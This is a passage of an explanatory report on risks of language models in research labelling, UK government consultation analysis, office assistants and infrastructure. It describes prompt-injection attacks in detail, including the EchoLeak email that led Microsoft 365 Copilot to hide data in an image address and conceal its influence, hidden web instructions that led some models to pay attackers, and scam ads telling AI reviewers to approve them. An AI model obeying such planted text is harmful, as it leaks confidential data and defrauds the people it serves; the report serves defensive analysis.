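The risk depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4o, it was 2% for recognising humour and 49% for judging the political leaning of news articles. In a task based on essays by eleven-year-olds about their future lives, some labels scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. When GPT-4o's labels did lead to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was within 10% of the size based on human labels in only 2.7% of cases.

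### Whether 31% is too high

In a commentary, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card finds the results convincing overall but questions some of the assumptions behind them. One is that the human labels are correct, when a good model may well be more reliable than a hurried online worker. Baumann and colleagues partly addressed this by removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. That probably also removed many of the hardest texts, so it could have raised or lowered the error rate.

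Card also doubts some of the hypotheses. Slightly over half came from automatic splits of the data, such as by length or by whether a text contained a certain word. Few researchers would care about such comparisons, and the word itself may influence the model's label, making its errors correlate with the groups. He suspects that researchers using good models and sensible prompts would find it much harder to produce false negatives for large, well-known differences.

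His third point concerns the 0.05 threshold. If the p value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, that counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the two results are practically the same. Baumann and colleagues found that in 61% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions, the estimate from the model's labels differed significantly from the human one. Counting only those would lower the rate of wrong conclusions from 31% to about 19%, which would still be far too high for a researcher who publishes without further checks.

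### Trying prompts until one works

The problem is worse when a researcher causes it deliberately. In p-hacking, a researcher analyses the same data in different ways, perhaps by dropping outliers or adding control variables, until the p value falls below 0.05. A researcher with a language model can do the same by changing the prompt or the model. Baumann and colleagues counted the hypotheses for which at least one of their combinations of prompt and model gave a wrong result.

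| What the researcher can choose from | Invent a difference | Hide a difference | Reverse a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 18 models, any prompt | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Any of the 7 best models, any prompt | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
| One of the 7 best models, if at least two prompts agree | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |
| One prompt, if at least two of the 7 best models agree | 61.1% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

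The number of attempts explains some of this. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. But these tests were not independent, because every model labelled the same texts for the same property. If the models had read the texts alike, their results would have agreed.

The paper's summary overstates the role of wording by attributing the result to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases". The search behind the 94.4% also covered 18 models, and Card suspects that the choice of model matters most. Wording still had a clear effect, since the best and worst prompts for the same model and task differed by more than ten points of F1 on average. General advice on prompts helps little, because prompt length and the inclusion of examples explained almost none of the variation in wrong conclusions.

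Baumann and colleagues distinguish their problem from p-hacking because the researcher changes the labels, not the analysis. Card replies that labelling with a model is analysis, so this is a special case of p-hacking. He is probably right, since the texts and the human labels stay the same throughout. But this special case is unusually easy to exploit. All the labels and confidence scores from GPT-4o and its smaller version cost about $520, whereas rehiring human annotators until they produced a convenient answer would be slow and expensive. Readers of the published study also see only the final prompt, which may look as sensible as the ones the researcher discarded.

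Honest researchers can do something similar without noticing. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the "garden of forking paths" argument that choices made after seeing the data can invalidate a p value, even if the researcher runs only one test. Someone who gets a surprising result may decide that the prompt was unclear and rewrite it. The new prompt may be better, but they might never have questioned the old one if they had welcomed the result.

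When models do the whole analysis, instructions can also change the conclusions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), telling AI analysts to actively search through different ways of analysing the data changed their conclusions far more than giving them different prior beliefs. Screening the analyses with an auditor reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Whether newer models are steadier

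The 18 models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Stronger models did better in the study, but with diminishing returns. The rate of wrong conclusions fell from 50% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 37% for the one with 8 billion, and only to 32% for the one with 70 billion. Newer models were not always better. Qwen3-32B was wrong in 34.6% of cases, compared with 31.5% for the older Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers also limited every answer to 20 tokens, which left no room to reason before choosing a label. Current models often reason first, and the study can't show how much that would help.

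*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several of the best-known measurements of sensitivity to wording, which date from 2024. In one, Llama 2 70B's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. Another covered 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the prompts changed which models ranked highest.

More recent work suggests some improvement but doesn't settle how sensitive the models of 2026 are. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 variations of prompts and found that those with better average results were also more stable when the style changed. The stable prompts tended to use specialist terms and explicit instructions. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models depend less on carefully crafted examples but may still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools. Researchers are also trying to reduce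 this sensitivity through training. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) trains models on the same question in four formats, from multiple choice to an open answer.

Even if the wording of a prompt had no effect on a model's answers, researchers would still have to choose which model to use. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds persistent disagreement even among frontier models, and argues that choosing one means choosing a particular pattern of errors. Two teams using different models could give them the same prompt and the same medical records and reach different conclusions about a drug's safety.

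### What the remedies cost

The most reliable remedy, though the least convenient, is to have people label a random sample. When Baumann and colleagues analysed only 1,000 human labels, the rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%. This was better on average than any method that used a model's labels, in a comparison that leaves out the smallest datasets. Even 100 human labels protected well against false positives, although such a small sample misses many real differences. Simply mixing human labels with a model's didn't work, because the false positive rate stayed between 30% and 38%.

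Statistical correction uses the human sample to estimate the model's bias and remove it. In the simplest version of one method, prediction-powered inference, the researcher takes the model's average over all the texts and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model marks 30% of party A's posts as hostile, and a person labels 100 of the party's posts chosen at random. If the model marked 31 of those 100 as hostile and the person marks 26, the corrected figure is 30 − 5 = 25%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this removes the bias because the model's two averages, in the sample and over all the texts, estimate the same quantity, so they cancel out and leave the human average.

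The correction is uncertain, though. If the person and the model disagreed on seven of the 100 posts, the margin of error on the five-point correction would be about five points, which could easily hide a real six-point gap between the parties. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off on a larger scale. One method, confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed or reversed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than analyses that combined human and model labels without correction.

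Card finds this puzzling, since in theory a correction should usually do better than the human labels alone. He cites a second study, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, in which one common correction was worthwhile only with at least 800 to 1,000 or so human labels. Labelling is the main expense. The software adds almost nothing, since *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ready-made packages for Python and R. Researchers may be able to get more from each human label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that corrected estimates improve when researchers keep the probability the model gives to every label, not just the most likely label.

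It takes researchers very little work to choose the model, the prompt and the test, and publish those choices, before the analysis. Doing so makes it much harder to search secretly for a prompt that gives the desired result. It is still necessary when results are corrected, because a researcher could correct the results of ten prompts and report the most convenient one. It doesn't prevent accidental wrong conclusions, since a prompt chosen in advance can be as misleading as any other. Researchers can also use a human-labelled sample to choose the model, but Baumann and colleagues found that this lowered the rate of wrong conclusions by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

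Reporting results over many prompts and models shows readers how fragile a finding is. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-analysed one published study with 960 combinations of choices, some of which used language models. The workload grows quickly, because five prompts, three models and three repeats already mean 45 readings of every text. Card doubts that anyone can list all the reasonable combinations, and a researcher could still influence the outcome by deciding which ones count as reasonable. Agreement across prompts can also mislead, because a model that takes sarcasm literally under every wording will give consistent but wrong results. The researcher will find the error only by comparing the results with human labels.

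## Government use of language models to read public submissions

Before a government changes a rule, it often publishes the proposal and invites anyone to comment. Officials then label each response with the arguments it contains and count the labels, much as the social scientists do. But respondents usually want to influence the result, and they may guess that a model will process what they write.

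### How Consult sorts responses

British departments run about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is developing a tool called Consult to sort the responses. As of September 2026, the team was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider roll-out in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, written for civil servants.

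According to DSIT's *Consult*, the official description from May 2025, the tool sends a series of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The model expands the consultation question with background on the policy.
2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It takes the responses in batches, grouped by that label, and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges the lists and rewords the themes so that they don't take a side.
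5. It goes through the responses again and assigns each one any themes that apply, with a reason.

Officials check the output twice. After the fourth step, they see the themes with example responses, and can merge, split, rename or add to them. After the fifth step, reviewers see each answer next to the themes Consult chose for it and correct the selection. A dashboard then shows how often each theme occurs.

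### What the evaluations measured

The first live test of Consult used a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers checked Consult's labels (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes later, larger tests on evidence sent to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales, and on a consultation about disability benefits.

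All three report F1, which here rises when Consult finds more of the reviewer's themes and falls when it adds others. If the reviewer picks themes A and C and Consult picks only A, F1 for that answer is two thirds. The figures for the water review come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The number of Scottish responses comes from the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

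| Consultation | Size | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, two reviewers | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 2,207 responses | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) | Median 23 seconds per answer |
| Water industry | Over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 22 hours in total |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers reviewed | 0.82 | 0.71 | Median 19 seconds per answer |

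Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240. Outside consultants can take months and charge up to £100,000 for a consultation.

The claim that Consult is at least as accurate as people is weaker. In the benefits test, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, while two reviewers chose identical themes for only 65%. But every reviewer started from Consult's suggestion, so this gap could appear whether or not Consult was right. If two reviewers each changed a quarter of the suggestions, independently of each other, each would agree with Consult on 75% of answers, but both would leave the suggestion alone on only about 56%. They would agree less with each other than with Consult unless they often made the same change.

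The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests that a tool could score higher when people correct its labels than when they label responses independently. The department's own, similar tool had an F1 score of 0.75 against independent labels and 0.93 against its own labels after people had corrected them. The two tests used different questions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap.

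Makinson and colleagues also argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than exact counts, and that Consult's rankings were nearly identical to the reviewers'. On one question, which they chose as an illustration, no theme moved more than one place. But the top two themes swapped places, so a minister who asked for the most common argument would have got a different answer from Consult than from the reviewers. Consult counted 318 mentions of theme A and 277 of theme B, whereas the reviewers counted 250 of A and 329 of B.

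### Planted instructions

DSIT says that it formats responses but doesn't change the free text, so an instruction in a response goes straight into the prompt. In the last step, the instruction can most easily change the labels of the response that contains it, which matters little among thousands of responses. The third step is more exposed because each batch puts many people's responses in one prompt, so one person's instruction to leave out a theme could affect how the model summarises the others' views. Software checks that the output has the right structure, but a list with one theme missing would pass that check. The theme may still turn up in other batches.

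Consult's reviewers would probably notice a planted sentence because, unlike the journal editor with a doctored PDF, they see the response as text, but somebody has to open that response first. The Scottish reviewers were keen to stop checking every response once they had more confidence in the labels. If officials read 500 of 50,000 responses at random, they have a 1% chance of seeing any particular one. The examples shown for each theme also won't reveal a theme that the model left out.

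DSIT's list of risks covers bias, the difficulty of explaining a model's output, specialist vocabulary and legal concerns, but not prompt injection. Neither the Scottish nor the benefits evaluation tested the effect of planted instructions. Lord Clement-Jones had raised the danger earlier, in a 2024 exchange reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. He asked whether the government had assessed prompt injection in material from outside, and whether it had detected any attacks. Lord Vallance, a minister, replied that the government had assessed the risk as part of its framework for generative AI and kept it under review.

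The experiment closest to this use comes from Spain. Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, built a mock assistant for officials who handle applications for local aid. They ran 3,000 attacks on models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Mistral, planting text in material that an applicant could submit. The attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time without defences and 2.3% of the time with all defences combined.

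The defences worked well against direct commands, such as one to send a file to the wrong office, but did little to stop attempts to falsify the summary. An applicant can falsify it by putting a false income figure in an attachment, where it looks like ordinary data. The combined defences also lowered the share of honest applications that the assistant processed entirely correctly, from 80.5% to 59.0%. A filter that screened the applicant's text first did not measurably lower that share, but 5.3% of attacks still succeeded. Consult does a different task with a different model, so its rates could be higher or lower.

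*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025) examines a related use, in which a model drafts a statement that citizens with different views could accept. Participants can attack such a system through their contributions, without special access or technical skill.

### Campaigns and copies

A campaign can make the counts misleading even if Consult labels every response correctly. Suppose 200 of 2,000 responses, or 10%, mention the cost of a proposal. If one person then writes and submits 500 more that all mention it, the share rises to 28%, which misrepresents how many people hold that view.

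Campaigns are also a normal way for people to take part. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 (96%) came through campaigns by four organisations. It showed readers where campaigns had affected the totals. It merged the answers to two campaign surveys with the rest where the questions matched, and noted where this had greatly increased the numbers. It reported separately on 970 responses that followed a single template and on 3,176 from a survey with different questions.

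This approach depends on knowing which responses belong to a campaign. The Consultation Institute warns of coordinated campaigns that submit hundreds of near-identical, AI-generated responses to create the appearance of broad support. If the organisers have a model word each response differently, a search for copies may miss them. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong* reports concern that foreign states could flood consultations in this way. Repetition may also affect the themes, since an argument that appears in nearly every batch is more likely to remain after the merging than one found in a single batch.

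Incubator for AI tested Consult on responses from a campaign about disability benefits. In the first round, Consult's F1 was 0.46 against one group of reviewers and 0.42 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging but doesn't explain the increase. Both rounds measured whether the labels were right, not whether Consult could detect coordinated responses or whether the campaign had distorted the totals.

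The Department for Transport's internal guidance offers some protection against misreading the results. It points out that people choose whether to respond, so the share who mention a theme doesn't estimate public opinion. It recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. But enough copies of one response can still make a minor view look dominant.

### Unusual answers

Evaluators looked more closely at unusual wording. DSIT tested the theme-finding steps on artificial responses and found that spelling and grammar mistakes made little difference. In the benefits consultation, Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who reported none. The Department for Transport found no systematic differences between demographic groups in its own tool's results.

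Responses with unusual arguments are harder to handle than responses with bad spelling. The Scottish reviewers used the label "Other", which covers reasons not on the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Consult had apparently recorded some people as giving no reason because their reason wasn't on the list.

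Some of these corrections don't point to a fault in the model. Reviewers sometimes added "Other" by mistake or to mark a negative response. They also found later that Consult's original, longer list had included most of the missing themes, and said they should have changed that list less. In the benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers as fitting none of the themes, an option Consult didn't have.

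### What a public body owes the people who respond

Since the Gunning case of 1985, English courts have expected public bodies that run consultations to conscientiously take the responses into account before deciding. DSIT mentions legal concerns about "preserving the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered", which it is discussing with lawyers and departments.

Good average accuracy doesn't satisfy this duty. Consult might summarise 49 consultations well but omit from its summary of the fiftieth the objection that a new rule would close rural clinics. The minister would then decide without knowing about the objection and wouldn't address it in the published reasons. If a patient challenged that decision in court, the other 49 summaries would be irrelevant. The challenge could still fail, because a court can refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been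 the same. Officials who work without a model also overlook arguments, and the Department for Transport notes that they sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, whereas its tool processes every response.

Using language models can also lead to unequal treatment of respondents. The water commission's policy experts individually read the long submissions from organisations such as water companies and regulators, while Consult helped to analyse the open answers to the questionnaire. This was reasonable because the long submissions didn't follow the questionnaire, but it meant that the public bore more of the risk of being misread. A planted instruction that works would also give one respondent influence that the others don't have, which is unfair even if it doesn't change the final decision.

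People can challenge the government's reasons only if they can trace a claim such as "most respondents were worried about safety" back to the responses. A department therefore needs to keep the original text, the prompts, the model version and the lists of themes before and after officials edited them. Consult links every theme to particular responses, and its code is public. The model's stated reason for each label is less useful as evidence, because the model generates that too.

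Outsiders who want to repeat an analysis also need the responses. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* (2025) records a minister's answer that the commission, not the government, must decide whether to publish the submissions it received. Consult has no appeal process for respondents either. DSIT reasons that the tool makes no decisions, and therefore leaves complaints to each department.

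### Rules for departments

The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance warns departments that internal systems are vulnerable, as well as public chatbots. It tells them to monitor all data going into a model and check its output. It advises against relying on a secret prompt layout, since attackers expect tricks such as placing the user's text above the instructions. It also calls for automated, continuous testing and regular security audits, and assigns some of the responsibility to lawyers and senior managers. This advice would cover Consult, but it is general and sets no minimum standard for a tool that reads consultations.

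In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which classes a use of AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements. A tool that sorts public comments would probably fall outside the definition if officials also read the comments, but it could fall within it if they based a decision mainly on the tool's summary.

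### Whether a person can stay involved at every step

US officials disagreed about human oversight at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, in a discussion mainly about AI agents. According to MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, while the agency restricts their access and monitors its networks continuously. He still said he wouldn't give an agent his own access rights.

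Rojas is right about the workload. Checking 100,000 answers takes more than 500 hours even at 19 seconds each, and the benefits consultation asked 17 questions. But his safeguards are suited to agents that can take actions, and they do little for tools that sort comments or score CVs.

Phogat's rule protects respondents only if the person in the loop reads their responses. The UK government has promised that officials will always use a searchable dashboard to review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses. An official could review both and still miss an argument that Consult did not identify as a theme.

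The Department for Transport uses a workable compromise in which officials read a random sample of responses before they approve the themes, and a formal check of the labels is optional. The department calculates the sample size so that officials can be about 95% confident of not missing a main theme. Reading the sample should reveal a missing main theme, whether it was left out by accident or because of a planted instruction. It works less well for rare arguments, because a random sample of 200 responses has about a 13% chance of missing an argument that 1% of respondents make.

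## EchoLeak: an email that could make an office assistant leak data

An instruction planted in a consultation response can distort Consult's themes and labels, but Consult has no confidential files to leak. Office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot do have access to confidential files. Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, where employees ask it to summarise their email or find information about a project. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak an organisation's internal data by emailing one of its employees. The team called the flaw EchoLeak.

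### How an unopened email reached the model

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks about a project, the system searches the emails and files the employee can access, selects passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential budget, even if the employee never opened the email.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the email contained instructions that looked like an ordinary business request. They led the model to put sensitive details from the internal documents into a web address and to include that address in its answer as the location of an image. The program displaying the answer then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address, with the data inside it, to a server the attacker controlled.

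The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer would not have shown that an outsider had influenced it.

Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. But the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that made the search retrieve the email, so the attacker couldn't fully control when the attack happened or which documents were in the prompt at the time.

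### Why three protections in a row failed

Microsoft had three protections that should have stopped EchoLeak. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses.

None of the three protections checked whether a stranger's email was causing internal data to leave the organisation. The classifier looked for text that resembled an attack, but this email resembled office correspondence. The filter recognised only some ways of writing a link. The browser rule allowed requests to a Microsoft service that could pass them on to addresses outside the approved list.

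If three protections each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through, but that calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can study each protection and adapt to it. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim Labs got past the protections separately and then combined the results. An email built that way may get through nearly every time.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral, who relied on public reports and ran no tests themselves, mention two measures. One removes certain links and images from incoming content, and the other lets organisations keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts.

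The second measure is more fundamental because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It follows the same principle as David C's advice to limit what a stranger's text can cause. Architectural defences such as CaMeL enforce such limits with ordinary code. But the measure makes the assistant less useful, since external messages often contain information an employee needs.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) calls the attack an extended variant of one already demonstrated on a dozen products. He expects the same problem in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An organisation can check for these three conditions without knowing anything about the model.

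### Whether anyone was harmed

EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, has the entry "Exploited: No". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind only in the sense that it worked on a commercial product. The data theft took place in the researchers' own tests.

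Customers largely have to take Microsoft's word for this, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. In a related attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which had access to a Gmail inbox, send private data to an outside address. The request came from the agent's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring systems, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests.

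### What it means for public offices

Governments also use Microsoft 365 Copilot. The UK's Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that 20,000 civil servants had used it in a trial during the last three months of 2024. Reddy and Gujral recommend that such assistants draw on internal sources by default and add external ones only when the user asks. This would suit an office that deals mainly with its own documents. It is harder for a ministry that answers letters from the public, or for a power company whose suppliers email maintenance notices, because that work depends on external messages.

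The repair limits only what the assistant can send out, so planted text can still change its answers, as with the recruiter's CV scores. An email might lead it to report falsely that a supplier has new bank details or that an inspection has moved to next month, and the employee would notice only by comparing the answer with the original messages.

### Planted instructions on the public web

EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible, but not how often people try one. Researchers can't search other people's inboxes, so most field measurements cover public web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of an October 2025 archive of the web for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Two reviewers then checked the matches, some of them in groups, to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject.

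This left 12,075 confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, out of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight pages in a million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The researchers sorted the instructions by purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
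| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote these instructions were apparently defending their sites against automated visitors. Only 48 instructions promoted a job candidate, and these were the most like those in the recruiter's CV.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 tests to see whether 13 models would follow the instructions when summarising a page. The rate of following them reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. Structure helps because it shows where a sentence comes from, such as a hidden comment. A deployer who converts pages to plain text to save tokens removes that information.

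In April 2026, Google published a scan of the same web archive, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had the Gemini model classify the results and checked the remaining cases by hand. They found mostly pranks, experiments, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. They also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, which they thought unlikely to work.

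Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no totals, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues reported a confirmed victim, because both counted texts without tracking what happened to the people whose systems read them.

Both searches would probably have missed EchoLeak, because they started by looking for telltale phrases and the EchoLeak email was worded to avoid them. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. The results are therefore good evidence that crude attempts are rare on ordinary web pages, but weak evidence about careful attacks. They provide almost no evidence about attacks by email, which someone who wants a particular ministry's data is more likely to try.

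### Criminals and their tools

Security companies have found more purposeful attempts by searching for them directly. Forcepoint found ten examples on live websites, including one with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

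*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text instructing any AI reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of this working on an ad-checking system in actual use.

The company Zscaler came closest to measuring financial harm. It found websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small cryptocurrency fee, and tested one of the sites on 26 models in an isolated environment. Four models paid, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested.

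Criminals have also started selling tools for indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes programs that cost from about $150 a month and generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. The invitations resemble EchoLeak most closely, because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an assistant may then summarise them. Proofpoint saw advertisements and samples, and called the techniques experimental. It acknowledged that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still said the July findings showed no wide exploitation.

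The latest figures come from the company Bitsight, which followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports a 67% rise in mentions of three topics together: AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a protocol for connecting models to tools. Discussion of AI in general grew by 45% on the same forums, so part of the rise reflects growing interest in AI overall. The figures also don't measure how many attacks took place.

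All these companies sell protection and have a commercial reason to stress the threat, so their finding of few confirmed successful attacks is more believable. Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals still do well by deceiving people and have little need to change their methods. If so, the low numbers reflect attackers' preferences more than the strength of anyone's defences, and could rise quickly as offices give assistants more access.

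### What incident records miss

The victim of a successful attack may see nothing to report. The organisers of ICML could identify 795 reviews written with a model because they had chosen the telltale phrases themselves, and researchers who test concealment have the same advantage. An ordinary deployer doesn't know what to look for, and an employee who receives a slanted summary has no reason to report it.

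A deployer who discovers an attack may not have to report it. European data protection law requires organisations to report many leaks of personal data, which would cover some attacks like EchoLeak. But organisations generally have no duty to report that a model followed a planted instruction and gave a candidate a higher score. The number of public incidents is therefore a minimum, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed.

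Incident databases can also overstate harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry on the Zscaler case, includes an AI-generated summary stating that the campaigns caused financial losses. SC Media's account of the wallet doesn't support that. Treating such entries as proven harm would count some attempted thefts as completed ones.

The most established records are CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security flaws. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. Administrators normally use these numbers to check whether their organisation has a vulnerable version of a program and needs to update it. Copilot's customers can't do that because they have no copy of their own to update. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, names the product but gives no version numbers. Microsoft says in the advisory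 that it issued the number only for transparency.

Vulnerability categories also fit EchoLeak poorly. The record published by GCVE puts it under "improper neutralization of special elements", which also covers SQL injection, and David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

A closed CVE entry means that the supplier has blocked one route. In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another command-injection flaw in Copilot, also rated 9.3 and with no known exploitation (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). It later recorded a further information-leak flaw (Microsoft, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*). The public descriptions are too brief to show whether the three flaws had a common cause. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach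 to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, which is hard to reconcile with a system that numbers each flaw and treats its repair as final.

Reddy and Gujral advise deployers to log prompts, the sources that the system retrieved and the requests it sent out. When researchers disclose a new attack, a deployer could then search old prompts for it and find successful attacks that nobody noticed at the time. The log would contain confidential documents, so it would need protection. If a supplier hosts the assistant, the deployer can search only what the supplier records and agrees to share.

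## Language models in power, water and hospital systems

A power company's pumps, turbines and switches run on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that manage physical processes. If the company's AI assistant misreads a supplier's email, staff who act on the wrong summary could wreck equipment or interrupt supply. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, give advice on using AI with OT in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The advice is voluntary, but EU law will impose duties on some uses in infrastructure.

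### How close language models get to the machinery

The agencies sort uses of AI with the Purdue model, a widely accepted way of arranging a plant's devices and networks by their distance from the physical process.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers that regulate one process | Small predictive models that spot anomalies |
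| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, stores of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that support office work, analysis of exported plant data |

Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, according to the agencies, while the lower levels mostly use predictive models trained on sensor data. A language model's mistake therefore usually has to pass through a person or another system before it affects equipment such as a pump.

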